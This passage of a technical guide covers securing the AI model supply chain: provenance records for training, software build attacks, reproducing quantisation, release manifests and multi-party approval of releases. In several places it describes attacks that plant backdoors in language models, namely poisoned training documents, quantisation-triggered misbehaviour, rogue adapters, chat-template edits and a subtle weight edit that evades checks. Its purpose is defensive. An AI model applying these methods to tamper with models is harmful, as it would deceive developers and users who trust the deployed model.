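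A developer can handle both problems by treating each segment between restarts as a separate build with its own statement. An engineer who wants to lower the learning rate commits the change, stops the job and starts a new segment from the last checkpoint. If stopping costs too much, the engineer can send the change through an interface that adds it to the external parameters. The change should not go into one of SLSA's optional extension fields, because deleting an extension should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. If a checker rejected any model whose statement had a "manual changes" extension, an attacker could get the model accepted by removing the extension.

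SLSA's top level depends on isolation, and Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the usual techniques for isolating a build are harder to apply to specialised training hardware. The thousands of connected machines used in training also read from shared storage, and each connection gives an attacker a possible way in.

Finally, nobody can normally repeat a large training run bit for bit. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time, but if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. In a large run, thousands of chips combine their results in an order that varies with network delays, so these differences accumulate and the final weights differ from run to run.

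An independent group can check a piece of software by building it again from the same source and comparing the two results. A difference suggests that someone interfered with one of the builds. Model developers lack this strong check because a second training run would cost as much as the first and give different weights even if no one interfered with either.

### Linking the stages

Each statement covers only one step, so the developer connects the steps by recording the output digest of each step as an input to the next. In the running example, pretraining restarted once.

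| Stage | Main recorded inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the pretraining data | Raw documents 3c11, filtering code 88e0 | Dataset b72d |
| Pretraining, first segment | Dataset b72d, training code, container | Checkpoint 6f05 |
| Pretraining, second segment | Checkpoint 6f05, dataset b72d, training code, container | Checkpoint 5d90 |
| Preparing the fine-tuning data | Raw conversations 90aa, filtering code 41c7 | Dataset e083 |
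| Fine-tuning | Checkpoint 5d90, dataset e083, training code, container | Final checkpoint a41f |

A checker starts with the digest of the final checkpoint, a41f, finds the statement with that subject, and verifies the signature and the builder. It then does the same for each input until it reaches material the developer didn't make, such as a purchased dataset or a container from a software company. The developer has to decide separately whether to trust that material.

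Suppose the insider alters checkpoint 6f05 before the second segment starts. The job hashes the files it loads and gets 0d3e. No statement from an earlier stage lists that output, so the job should not start training. The check works only if the job hashes the weights it loads. A job that copied the expected digest from a configuration file would record 6f05 and train on the altered weights.

The chain can grow to dozens of statements, and every program that uses the model would have to verify them all. SLSA's verification summary format lets one trusted checker verify the whole chain and sign a single result for the final digest, so other programs need to check only that result. An attacker who takes over the checker can approve any model, so the developer has to protect it as carefully as the signing service.

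### What Google built

In April 2024 Google was adopting SLSA's format to sign the provenance of its models. Each signed statement ties a model to the service account (an identity for an application, not a person) that trained it. Google aims to prevent insiders from overwriting weights undetected by checking every model against the expected signing keys. Its catalogue gives each version of a model or dataset a unique identifier and a SHA-256 hash.

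The account identity is only a small part of the example statement. Getting the full list of inputs is harder, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe several ways to do it.

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in the libraries | The code that reads data and saves checkpoints notes each file it handles | Programs that read files some other way escape the record |
| Harvesting storage logs | The developer reconstructs the inputs from logs of every file access | Low-level logs are hard to match to particular models |
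| Execution sandbox | Each job declares its inputs and outputs, and a sandbox blocks and records everything else | Every team has to run its work inside the sandbox |

Only the sandbox prevents undeclared inputs, while the other methods at best record what happened. Google was exploring the use of its existing data-access logs because sandboxing a training run seemed difficult and expensive. That choice is understandable, but it leaves the company short of SLSA level 3, which requires isolation. The paper's claim that Binary Authorization for Borg and SLSA address nearly every risk it discusses is therefore too strong for models. It also calls the higher SLSA levels "particularly challenging" for models and lists protection of the training process as an open question.

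The paper recommends signing every checkpoint of a long run on shared machines, so that an attacker can't make an interrupted job resume from a corrupted one. But the signing library left this off by default because of the delay. The running example's checkpoints could reach perhaps 4 TB, because a checkpoint for resuming training also includes the optimiser's state. Hashing 4 TB would take roughly ten minutes at the 6.7 GB per second that Sigstore's tool reached on a much smaller model, so a job that saved every three hours and waited each time would lose more than 5% of its time. Hashing on a separate machine while training continued would avoid most of this loss, but an attacker could alter the files before the hash was ready.

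It is also unsettled how much to record about the data. The statement could contain only a dataset's name, but then the developer couldn't later show that the dataset hadn't changed. It could instead commit to each example. For 10 billion pretraining documents, the SHA-256 digests would take up 320 GB, but the statement would need only the 32-byte root of a Merkle tree built from them. If the developer kept the tree, it could later use about 34 of its digests to prove that a particular document was in the training set.

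### Public tools

The Sigstore project's *SLSA for Models* shows developers how to generate provenance on GitHub's automation service and on Google Cloud. Its example trains a small image classifier on CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny pictures, using TensorFlow or PyTorch. The documentation leaves training on accelerators, and training that takes several hours, to future work, so it does not cover large language models.

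The tool also has trouble with models stored as a folder of files. It can record a digest for each file, but these differ from the digest that the signing tool computes, and the project postponed full support until SLSA settles on a method. The running example, with its 160 files, would have this problem. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using one root digest across all such documents, which would solve the problem if all the tools computed the digest the same way.

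Progress since then looks slow. When Sigstore released version 1.1.1 of its signing tool in October 2025, the package page still listed provenance for models as a separate project. In announcing a conference talk for October, OpenSSF (2026) stated that AI models "remain outside established provenance frameworks". The speakers had reason to stress the gap because they were presenting a combination of existing tools. But the problems they list, including unverifiable training environments and fragmented records, match the difficulties Google described two and a half years earlier.

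### AIBoMGen

AIBoMGen, a research prototype from Ghent University (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, *AIBoMGen*, 2026), takes the sandbox idea further by training the model itself and observing the process. It is meant to produce a record that doesn't depend on the engineer's honesty. The engineer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings through a web interface, but can't log in to the machines or upload code. A worker then runs a fixed training program in a locked-down container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record. The platform also produces a signed bill of materials, a structured list of everything that went into the model.

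Anyone with the platform's public key can check the record. They can also submit a file to see whether its hash matches the one from training.

The team timed how long it took to produce the record on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. Training took from 13 seconds for 5 passes over the data to 231 seconds for 100 passes. Producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds in every case, about 3% of the training time for the shortest runs and less than 0.2% for the longest. This time stays nearly constant because it depends on the size of the files, not the length of training. Hashing an 800 GB model would take minutes, which is still trivial compared with weeks of training.

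AIBoMGen's main drawback is that it restricts what engineers can run. It supports only some basic TensorFlow tasks, and engineers who want to use their own training script must first get it built into the platform. Researchers at an AI company rewrite their training code constantly and would not accept this for experiments. Requiring a locked-down trainer is more reasonable for the last run before a release, when the code should already have passed review.

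The prototype uses a single signing key for everything, and someone who broke out of the container could still corrupt the process. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping keys in hardware modules and giving each project its own key.

Other research systems rely on hardware. Atlas, by Spoczynski, Melara and a colleague, uses an Intel feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can prove which program is running. AICert uses a security chip to tie the training configuration, dataset hashes and output weights to the state of the machine at start-up. The Ghent team objects that such systems add cost and dependence on one supplier, and that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's protected environments. But these systems also reduce how much a developer has to trust its own administrators, which may justify the cost for a company worried about insiders in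 its infrastructure team.

### When the builder is compromised

When Google (2025) presented its model-signing work, it stated that the guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. Provenance also depends on trustworthy infrastructure, and a series of attacks on ordinary software shows what happens when it isn't.

In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders on the company's build server inserted a backdoor that reached thousands of companies and the US government. Source code review could not have caught it, because the malicious code entered during the build. Provenance from that server would still have listed the right source and the right builder. *SLSA for Models* names SolarWinds as the kind of attack that SLSA protects against. But isolation only stops attackers who come through another build, and attackers who control the platform itself can also control what it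 records. SLSA plans a Build Environment track to help detect tampering with the core components of the build machine, but version 1.2 doesn't include it.

In December 2024, attackers poisoned the cache, a store of reusable files, used by the GitHub release workflow of Ultralytics, which makes a popular image-recognition package for Python. The workflow then published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. A few days later, the attackers used a leftover upload token to publish two more versions without the workflow. A rule that accepted only packages with provenance from the official workflow would have stopped the second pair but not the first.

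The clearest case is the 11 May 2026 attack on TanStack, an open-source project that publishes its web application components through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis named after the malware, describes the attack in three steps.

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from an outside copy of the repository. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the privileges of the real repository.
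2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the separate release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow ran, it loaded the poisoned cache. The attacker's code searched the memory of the machine, found the identity token that the workflow used for signing and publishing, and published packages directly.

According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, 84 malicious package files across 42 packages appeared within six minutes. They were the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI.

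Every statement in the provenance was accurate. It named the real repository, the real release workflow and the main branch, so a checker that required the expected builder would have accepted the packages. Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity on the day of the attack, reported that the packages carried Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project later corrected this, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation.

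### What isolation would have changed

Level 3 forbids two things the attacker did. One build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, so the release workflow would never have loaded the malicious files. A build must also have no access to the secrets that sign its provenance, so even if the attacker's code had entered the release workflow another way, it could not have used the signing identity for packages the attacker chose.

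Both lessons apply to training. Segments of a long run share a checkpoint store, which works like the TanStack cache because one job writes files there and a later one relies on them. Without a digest check, any job that can write to the store can influence the final model. Compiled code and software packages that many jobs share on a cluster create the same risk.

The usual way of obtaining a signing identity for models resembles the one that failed. In Sigstore's proposed design, the training workflow uses its identity token to obtain a short-lived certificate. If that token is in the training job's memory, any malicious library in the job can take it and sign another model. A safer design keeps the token out of the job and leaves signing to a separate service, which runs none of the researchers' code and fills in the statement from its own records.

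SLSA describes the step from level 2 to level 3 as moving trust from each developer to the platform, so the people who control the platform still have to be trusted. On GitHub, for example, a project reaches level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing its own, and whoever controls that workflow can affect every project that uses it. At an AI company, the equivalent would be the few engineers who maintain the training platform, and their changes need the two-person review of Source level 4 more than anyone else's.

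Isolation also can't help if the malicious code is part of the approved build. If engineers list a compromised library as a dependency, the training job will run it inside the isolated environment. The provenance statement will list the library's digest, which is useful once someone discovers the problem.

Monitoring can catch some of the remaining attacks. Both TanStack runs that published malicious packages failed because a test detected a problem, but the packages were already out. Standard checking tools don't check whether a run succeeded. According to SLSA, an alert on packages from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. A model developer could similarly raise an alarm whenever a signed checkpoint comes from a job that crashed, finished at an unexpected time or doesn't appear in the scheduler's records.

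### Accurate records of poisoned data

Provenance records can be accurate even when the training data is poisoned. Suppose an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents, which earlier research found to be enough for a backdoor, on websites that the developer's crawler visits. The crawler collects them, the filter lets them through and the platform hashes the dataset. Every statement in the provenance chain is correct, from the raw documents to the final checkpoint, but the model has a backdoor. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in AIBoMGen, which checks a dataset's structure but not its quality or intent.

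The Coalition for Secure AI lists data provenance among the most effective defences against poisoning. It works well against an insider who edits the dataset after the developer has recorded its digest, because the next stage will find that the data no longer matches the digest. It can also expose an unexplained transformation between the raw and cleaned data. It cannot detect poison that was already in the data when the record began, so the developer still has to inspect the data itself.

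The records become much more useful once someone finds the poison. The developer can search them for every model that used the dataset, including models fine-tuned from one of those, and examine or retrain only the affected ones. *SLSA for Models* makes the same argument about a vulnerable version of a training framework. If the developer recorded a digest for each document, it can find exactly which training sets contained the 250 documents, whereas with only a dataset name it has to suspect every model that used a dataset of that name.

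## Keeping the record intact through quantisation and other conversions

The provenance chain in the running example ends at the final checkpoint, a41f, which is 800 GB of weights in a layout that suits training. The servers load a 400 GB version in a different layout. Its digest doesn't match a41f, so a server can't use the checkpoint's signature to check the files it loads.

### From the checkpoint to the served files

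Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. In the simplest method, a program takes a group of weights, picks a scale s and turns each weight w into a whole number:

code = round(w / s), limited to the range −128 to 127 for 8 bits

After quantisation, the server multiplies each stored code by a scale and uses the result in place of the original weight. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 gets the code 12, and the server uses 0.12. A checker can't recover 0.1234 from 12, so they can't undo the conversion and compare the result with the original.

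Developers may also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights from a later round of fine-tuning. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common type, LoRA, in which the software multiplies two narrow matrices, B and A, and adds the product to a large weight matrix W, giving W + BA. A 10,000 by 10,000 matrix W contains 100 million numbers, while an adapter of width 16 for it needs only 320,000. A developer can merge the product into W, which changes nearly every number in W, or load the adapter separately, in which case someone could change the model by replacing one small file.

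The weights must also be converted to fit the chips. NVIDIA's *TensorRT-LLM Checkpoint* describes a workflow that converts a model into one weight file per GPU, builds an "engine" from those files and loads it. A model split across eight GPUs therefore has different files from the same model split across four. According to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, the engine builder times several ways of doing each calculation and keeps the fastest, and random noise in the timings can affect which one it picks when two are close. Two engines built from the same weights will therefore typically give slightly different results. Engineers can prevent this by saving the choices from one build and reusing them in the next.

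A company that runs a model on several kinds of chip needs a version for each. Anthropic, quoted in InfoQ (2025), says that it serves Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, that each needs its own optimisations, and that it holds all versions to strict equivalence standards. Conversions can also go wrong without an attacker. In 2025, a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 on Google's chips for almost two weeks.

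An insider who can write to the conversion service could alter its output, point the converter at another checkpoint or merge in an unlisted adapter. Tests of the original 800 GB model would miss all of these changes.

### Can anyone repeat a conversion?

A checker could catch all three by running the conversion again and comparing digests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) measured how often outsiders could do this for public models. It studied files in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. People other than the developer usually make these files from the released weights and upload them to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

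The researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and dropped two that contained no weights. For each of the remaining 198, they checked whether an outsider could get the full-precision weights, the version of the quantising program, any calibration data, and details of the build environment, such as the compiler and type of processor. None of the 198 supplied everything, so none was independently verifiable.

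That figure reflects missing records more than impossible conversions. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed that part of the test on its metadata alone. The weights and calibration data were available for 148 of the repositories under the more generous of the study's two counting rules.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four models, from a publisher that discloses more than most. Using only the models' description pages, they reproduced one of the eight. The pages omitted the recipe for each tensor (a block of weights). The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard 4-bit mix, but the publisher had stored some tensors in three of the models at higher precision. The pages also omitted the setting for floating-point contraction, a compiler option that controls how often the processor rounds.

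Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 1.05 − 1.29. If it rounds the product, 1.2915, to 1.29 before subtracting, it gets 0. If it combines the two operations and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0015. A quantising program tries many scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are nearly tied, a difference this small can change which one the program keeps, and therefore the stored codes.

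With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, the usual type in servers, and five of eight matched on an Arm processor. The default x86 build already had contraction off, so only the recipe changed the result there, while the 4-bit files on Arm needed both settings. The file that failed on both processors came from an older release of llama.cpp, which tailored its code to the publisher's own machine. Each of the other two failures on Arm was due to a single tensor, in which the two processors store blocks of zeros differently.

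In a separate test of four formats, default builds on the two processors gave different results for three. Turning contraction off made the results match for all four and increased the model's prediction error by 0.06%, which is within the noise. Even so, llama.cpp had not made this setting the default by September 2026.

Calibration was harder to repeat. In this step, some quantisers run sample text through the model to estimate which weights matter most, and save the result in a file called an importance matrix. When the researchers recomputed this matrix from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the publisher's exactly. Quantising with their matrix instead of the publisher's changed 141 of 335 tensors. A checker therefore needs the original matrix and its digest, not just the sample text.

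### Why a tolerance is not enough

Liu and Tsai tested whether a checker could accept a rebuilt file that is nearly the same as the original, using a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters. An untampered rebuild in another environment changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. An attacker who moves a 4-bit code by one step typically shifts the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much, so a checker can look for tampering by counting the large shifts.

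This test has a detection floor, the smallest share of altered weights it reliably catches. The floor was 0.02% when the two environments being compared were known, and about 0.2% when the test had to allow for all five pairs of environments in the study. At the higher floor, an attacker could change up to about two million weights, scattered at random, and pass them off as rounding differences.

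An attacker who picks the weights carefully needs to change far fewer of them. To choose its next word, the model scores each candidate using its own row of numbers. Liu and Tsai moved the numbers in one such row by single steps. The model stores that row in a finer 6-bit format, in which most single steps are small enough to look like noise. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and all three of the study's statistics missed the edit. The method worked on two of three prompts, and changing one answer is much less than planting a useful backdoor. But the result is enough to rule out "nearly the same" as a test, and they conclude that a checker should demand an exact match.

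### What carries over to a developer's own converter

The 0/198 result is not an estimate of how well AI companies keep their records, because the study measured public files that were mostly converted by other people on their own computers. A developer that runs its own converter can record every setting and run the program in one fixed container on one type of processor. IBM already has an automated pipeline that converts, tests and publishes its Granite models in GGUF format, as IBM's *gguf* describes.

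The technical findings also apply inside a company, where a label such as "8-bit" still doesn't fully specify the conversion and a routine compiler upgrade can unintentionally change the weights. The share of differing bytes grew as model size increased from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so a model with 400 billion might need an even wider tolerance.

Some developers will find quantisation harder to reproduce than the study suggests. Liu and Tsai tested it only on CPUs and left out GPU-based methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which may not produce identical bytes each time.

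Signing the output isn't enough, because a compromised conversion service would still sign with its genuine key. Someone else has to check the work.

### Repeating the conversion

1. The conversion service records the digests of the checkpoint, the converter's container, the recipe and any calibration file. It signs these together with the digest of its output, 7be2 in the running example.
2. A second machine, run by different administrators, fetches the same inputs and checks their digests.
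3. It runs the converter and computes its own output digest.
4. If the result is 7be2, the second machine signs a statement confirming the match. If not, the release stops until someone explains the difference.

This approach requires the complete set of build tools, a deterministic environment and about as much computing power as the original build, according to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026). Developers can't meet the last two requirements when training a large model, but they can meet all three for many conversions. Hashing the 1.2 TB of inputs and outputs would take about three minutes at the speed Sigstore's tool reached on a much smaller model.

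Most of the cost is the engineering needed to get identical bytes and keep getting them. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) report in *Attestable Builds* that Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. A model developer has a smaller task because only a handful of converters need fixing.

The check works if at least one of the two machines is uncompromised. It fails if an attacker has tampered with the converter, because both machines then run the same bad code and produce the same bad output. To guard against this, the second team can build its own copy of the converter from reviewed source code. The second machine also needs the complete weights, which gives a thief one more place to steal them from.

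### Converting on an isolated builder

The alternative is to run the conversion once, in a place its operators can't interfere with. *Kettle*, a paper by Arko and Asad (2026), describes such a system for ordinary software. It uses a trusted execution environment, the kind of hardware isolation that Atlas relies on, to shield a whole virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor from the computer's administrators. Applied to the running example, it would work like this:

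1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes everything it loads, from the firmware to the build program.
2. The builder checks the checkpoint and other inputs against their expected digests, runs the conversion and hashes the output.
3. It writes a provenance statement in SLSA's format.
4. The processor signs a report containing the start-up measurement, the digest of the statement and a one-time number from whoever requested the build.
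5. A checker verifies the processor maker's signature and looks up the measurement in a list of accepted builders. It then compares the digest of the statement with the report, and the digests of the files with the statement.

Malicious code can't steal a signing key from the builder, because the processor's security hardware holds the key. Hugenroth and colleagues tested a similar design on software builds. Isolation added 42 seconds at the start and made builds about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox. Neither team tested anything like an 800 GB model. A conversion that needs GPUs would also need isolation that covers them.

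The developer now has to trust the processor maker, whose hardware may have flaws. Arko and Asad exclude attacks by someone who can physically tamper with the machine, which matters if the builder is in a cloud company's data centre. Malicious code inside the conversion is also a danger, because the processor protects the virtual machine from outsiders but not from programs running inside it. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore run the build in a second sandbox inside the virtual machine, a protection Kettle did not yet have.

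| | Repeat the conversion | Isolated builder |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker does | Runs the conversion again | Checks one hardware signature and a few digests |
| Main cost | Making the conversion deterministic | Special processors and a slower build |
| Who has to be honest | At least one of the rebuilding teams | The processor maker and whoever has physical access |
| What defeats it | A poisoned converter that both teams use | A hardware flaw, or a poisoned converter |
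| Where it fits | Quantisation on ordinary processors | GPU-based conversions that vary from run to run |

A developer mainly worried about its own staff should repeat the conversion wherever it can, because a mismatch is clear evidence that doesn't depend on trusting a chip. Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest combining both kinds of evidence by repeating a deterministic build on processors from different makers, so that the result holds if at least one maker is trustworthy.

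*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an isolated builder that publishes digests of private source code, settings and output without revealing any of them. A developer could similarly use an isolated builder to show a regulator that its served weights came from a particular checkpoint, without handing over the weights or the checkpoint.

### Checking a random sample

If a full repeat is too expensive, a checker can recompute randomly chosen pieces. Suppose the converted file has N units, of which an attacker has altered m. One random check misses the alteration with probability 1 − m/N, so t checks catch it with probability of about

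1 − (1 − m/N)^t

For N = 1,000,000 and m = 100, each check misses 99.99% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 30,000 checks, the point at which 0.9999^t falls to 0.05. As a rule of thumb, 95% takes about 3N/m checks. The formula assumes that the checker may draw the same unit twice. A checker that avoids repeats needs far fewer checks when the sample is large, as in the last two rows below. The table divides the 400 GB file into a million units of 400 KB.

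| Altered units | Checks for 95% detection | Converted data recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 120 MB |
| 100 | 30,000 | 12 GB |
| 10 | 260,000 | 104 GB |
| 1 | 950,000 | 380 GB |

Sampling needs few checks to catch an attacker who alters many units, but the edit that produced "hot" changed a single row, which in this file would probably fit in one or two units. Liu and Tsai use the example of a model with 7 billion parameters and 27 million units. If an attacker altered 100 units, about 810,000 checks would give a 95% chance of detection. But unless the developer had hashed the original weights in a tree, the checker would also have to download all 14 GB of them to confirm the inputs, and might as well repeat the whole conversion.

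The converter must commit to its complete output before the checker picks the sample, or an attacker could alter only the units outside the sample. Sampling makes sense only when the checker is recomputing the conversion. A server that already has a trusted digest of the file should hash all 400 GB.

### What the release manifest lists

A model with intact weights can still behave differently if something around them changes. The developer therefore needs a release manifest, a signed list of everything that goes live together, with each item identified by its digest.

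| Item | What someone could do if the manifest left it out |
|---|---|
| Converted weights for each type of chip | Swap the version in one cloud |
| Source checkpoint, recipe, calibration file and converter | Convert a different model, or the right one with a doctored program |
| Adapters | Load extra training on top of the approved weights |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Change the text the model receives |
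| Serving software and compiled engine | Alter the model's calculations or its answers |
| Serving settings, such as numerical precision | Run the model in a way nobody tested |
| System prompt and filter settings | Give new standing instructions or switch off a safeguard |

The chat template is easy to overlook. It is a short text that the serving software uses to arrange a conversation in the form the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that a GGUF file contains the template alongside the weights, so someone can change it with ordinary editing tools and no access to training. Accidental template errors can also severely reduce a model's performance. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, found that two files of a coding model that had no template solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks, compared with 98 and 101 when given the right template.

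Serving settings are the hardest to keep track of, because engineers adjust them to save money. Batching, for example, means that a server processes several users' requests together. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) treats it as something that may affect whether a model refuses harmful requests, as well as speed. A practical rule is to list any setting that can change an answer and leave out those that only affect where a request goes.

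Any edit to the manifest changes its digest, so a reworded system prompt produces a new release. Developers can limit the extra work by giving the weights their own signed manifest and listing its digest in the larger one. A new prompt then leaves the weights' entry unchanged, so tests that depend only on the weights remain valid.

### Testing the version that goes live

An exact match between two conversions shows only that the converter worked as intended. Patodiya tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, another program for running models locally, and found seven that solved at most 6 of the 164 tasks. She rebuilt five of them from the original weights, and all five matched exactly, so the recipe itself had broken the models. Adding calibration to one of them raised its score from zero to between 76 and 113 at three of its four failing settings. These were small models stored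 with two or three bits per weight, so an 8-bit version of a large model is much less likely to collapse. But no digest check could have found the problem, and Patodiya's first screening test took about 30 seconds per file.

Quantisation can also shift safety behaviour without breaking the model. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) summarises earlier audits in which the effects on refusals went in opposite directions depending on the model and method. A developer therefore can't correct for the change with a fixed allowance.

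An attacker can exploit this gap. Many slightly different full-precision weights round to the same code, which leaves room to adjust the original without changing the converted version. *Mind the Gap* presents an attack on GGUF that uses this room to make a model that looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantised. An insider who trained the final checkpoint this way would defeat both remedies, because even an untampered conversion would produce the misbehaving model. Liu and Tsai say that repetition cannot catch such attacks. When they ran the published code on a small model, they did not get a working attack, so the attack may take some skill.

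Li and colleagues achieved a similar effect by training only an adapter to respond to the rounding errors that quantisation leaves in an unmodified base model. One such adapter, a content filter, labelled restricted requests unsafe when the base model ran at full precision but safe once it was quantised. The attack also worked with quantisation settings they had not used in training, so keeping the settings secret is a poor defence.

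The proposed defence is to run the same test questions before and after quantisation and flag any group of questions with too many new errors. The developer repeats the comparison whenever the quantisation settings change. The defence helps only if the questions cover the topic the attacker chose.

The developer should run its main safety evaluations on the converted 400 GB version, with the settings in the release manifest. If it serves several versions, it could run all of these evaluations on the most widely used one and only the before-and-after comparison on the others. The test system should compute the digests of the files it loads and include them in its signed results, because a report on "the final model" could be about either a41f or 7be2.

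## Approving a promotion with more than one person

The running example now has a release manifest, which lists the converted weights 7be2 and everything that goes live with them, and a signed report of how that version behaved in tests. Someone still has to decide that the 1,000 servers may load that version. If one person can both approve and carry out the release, an attacker needs only that person's account to control the fleet, however good the signatures and provenance are.

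Developers guard against this with multi-party approval, a rule that two or more people must consent to an action. It depends on separation of duties, which means dividing a process so that no one person or account can complete it alone.

### The approval step in order

1. Request. An engineer asks for manifest 52d8 to replace the current one, 0b6c, on the production fleet. The request identifies both by digest and specifies which servers and users it covers.
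2. Evidence. The engineer attaches the signed statements: the provenance chain back to checkpoint a41f, the repeated conversion that matched 7be2, the test results, and a list of differences between the two manifests. Software checks every signature and confirms that each statement concerns a digest in the manifest. If one doesn't, the request goes back before anyone reviews it.
3. Review. The approval system picks reviewers from a fixed list. The requester can't choose them or be one of them, and neither can anyone who trained or converted the model.
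4. Approval. Each reviewer signs an approval of that digest, with an expiry date.
5. Deployment. A service account that no person can log in to counts the valid approvals, checks the digests again and starts the rollout. It can't create or edit approvals.

Reviewers can't evaluate a model by reading its weights, so they mostly judge the evidence and the list of differences. If the request describes a rewording of the system prompt but the list shows a new adapter, a reviewer can spot the mismatch in seconds.

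*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes rules for weighing such evidence in software and hardware engineering. Each source counts only for what it can establish, so a passing software test can't show that a person with authority agreed. A pass doesn't cancel a failure on the same point. Once checking starts, nobody may change the criteria for that release, so a team can't relax a threshold its model has missed. Koch has published code and tests for the scheme but no results from real use.

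### Why reviewers should approve a digest and not a name

Whoever maintains the company's model registry can point a release name at different files, as with a tag. Suppose two reviewers approve "assistant-5, release candidate 2" on Tuesday, when that name refers to 52d8. On Wednesday an engineer points it at a manifest with an extra adapter. The deployment service finds two genuine approvals for the name and rolls out a model that neither reviewer has seen.

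If the approval contains the digest 52d8, the altered manifest has a different digest and no approvals. But an attacker can still misuse an approval of the right digest, so the signed record needs a few more fields:

```
request:          promotion 118
action:           replace production release, both clouds
releaseManifest:  sha256 52d8...
rollbackTo:       sha256 0b6c...
approvalRules:    sha256 d4a0...
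validFrom:        2026-03-05T10:00Z
expires:          2026-03-07T10:00Z
uses:             1
approver:         reviewer 3, safety evaluation
```

The action field stops someone from using an approval for a small internal trial to launch the model to the public. The expiry and single-use limit stop an attacker from reusing old approvals to bring back a release with a weakness the developer has since fixed. The digest of the approval rules ties the decision to the rules in force at the time. Koch proposes that the system check all this again immediately before acting, including whether each approver still has the authority to approve.

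The expiry limits when the rollout may start, not how long the model may run, because servers restart for months after a launch and can't get fresh signatures each time.

### Which duties to keep apart

| Duty | Don't combine with | What one person could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Evaluate | Plant a backdoor and choose tests that miss it |
| Convert the weights | Repeat the conversion as a check | Alter the served files and confirm that they match |
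| Evaluate | Approve | Pass the model, then count as an independent reviewer of that result |
| Approve | Request | Consent to their own request |
| Sign | Train or convert | Give a substitute model the official signature |
| Deploy | Sign | Sign any file and roll it out, if the servers check only signatures |
| Administer the approval system | Any other duty | Add a second account, approve twice and delete the account |
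| Read the logs | Deploy, or administer the approval system | Investigate their own irregular release and report nothing |

Most of these combinations of duties remove only one safeguard. But an administrator of the approval system can get around the whole approval process without holding another duty, by editing the list of approvers or lowering the number required. Changes to the approval rules therefore need at least as many approvals as a promotion does.

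A person can hold a dangerous combination of duties that their job title doesn't show. An engineer who can edit the deployment service's code effectively holds the duty to deploy, regardless of their official role. The same is true of an AI agent with that engineer's access rights.

Fewer than eight people can cover the eight duties. One person can both train and convert the model if someone else repeats the conversion, and the evaluation team can also read the logs.

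The table applies two controls from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue known as SP 800-53 from the US standards agency NIST. Under control AC-5, an organisation identifies and documents the duties that need separating and sets access rights to match. NIST's notes on AC-5 include the general rule behind the table's last two rows, that people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions.

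NIST's CM-5(4), dual authorization, requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to the components an organisation lists. Both need enough skill to judge whether the change is correct. An AI developer should list the release manifest, the approval rules and the deployment service. NIST includes AC-5 (separation of duties) in its standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems but leaves CM-5(4) out of all its standard sets, so a company can meet a standard set without ever requiring a second person.

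### How much a second or third approver adds

Suppose an attacker controls each approver's account with probability p, independently of the others, and the rule requires k approvals out of n people. The attacker can approve a model if they control at least k accounts, which has probability

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. With five approvers and p = 2%, the chance that the attacker controls no accounts is 0.98⁵ = 0.90392. The chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.09224. That leaves 0.00384, or 0.38%, for two or more. The last column of the table below adds a 1% chance of an event that hands the attacker every account at once.

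| Rule | Independent accounts | With a 1% chance of losing all accounts together |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 2% | 3.0% |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Two of five | 0.38% | 1.4% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 1.0% |
| Any two of twenty | 6.0% | 6.9% |

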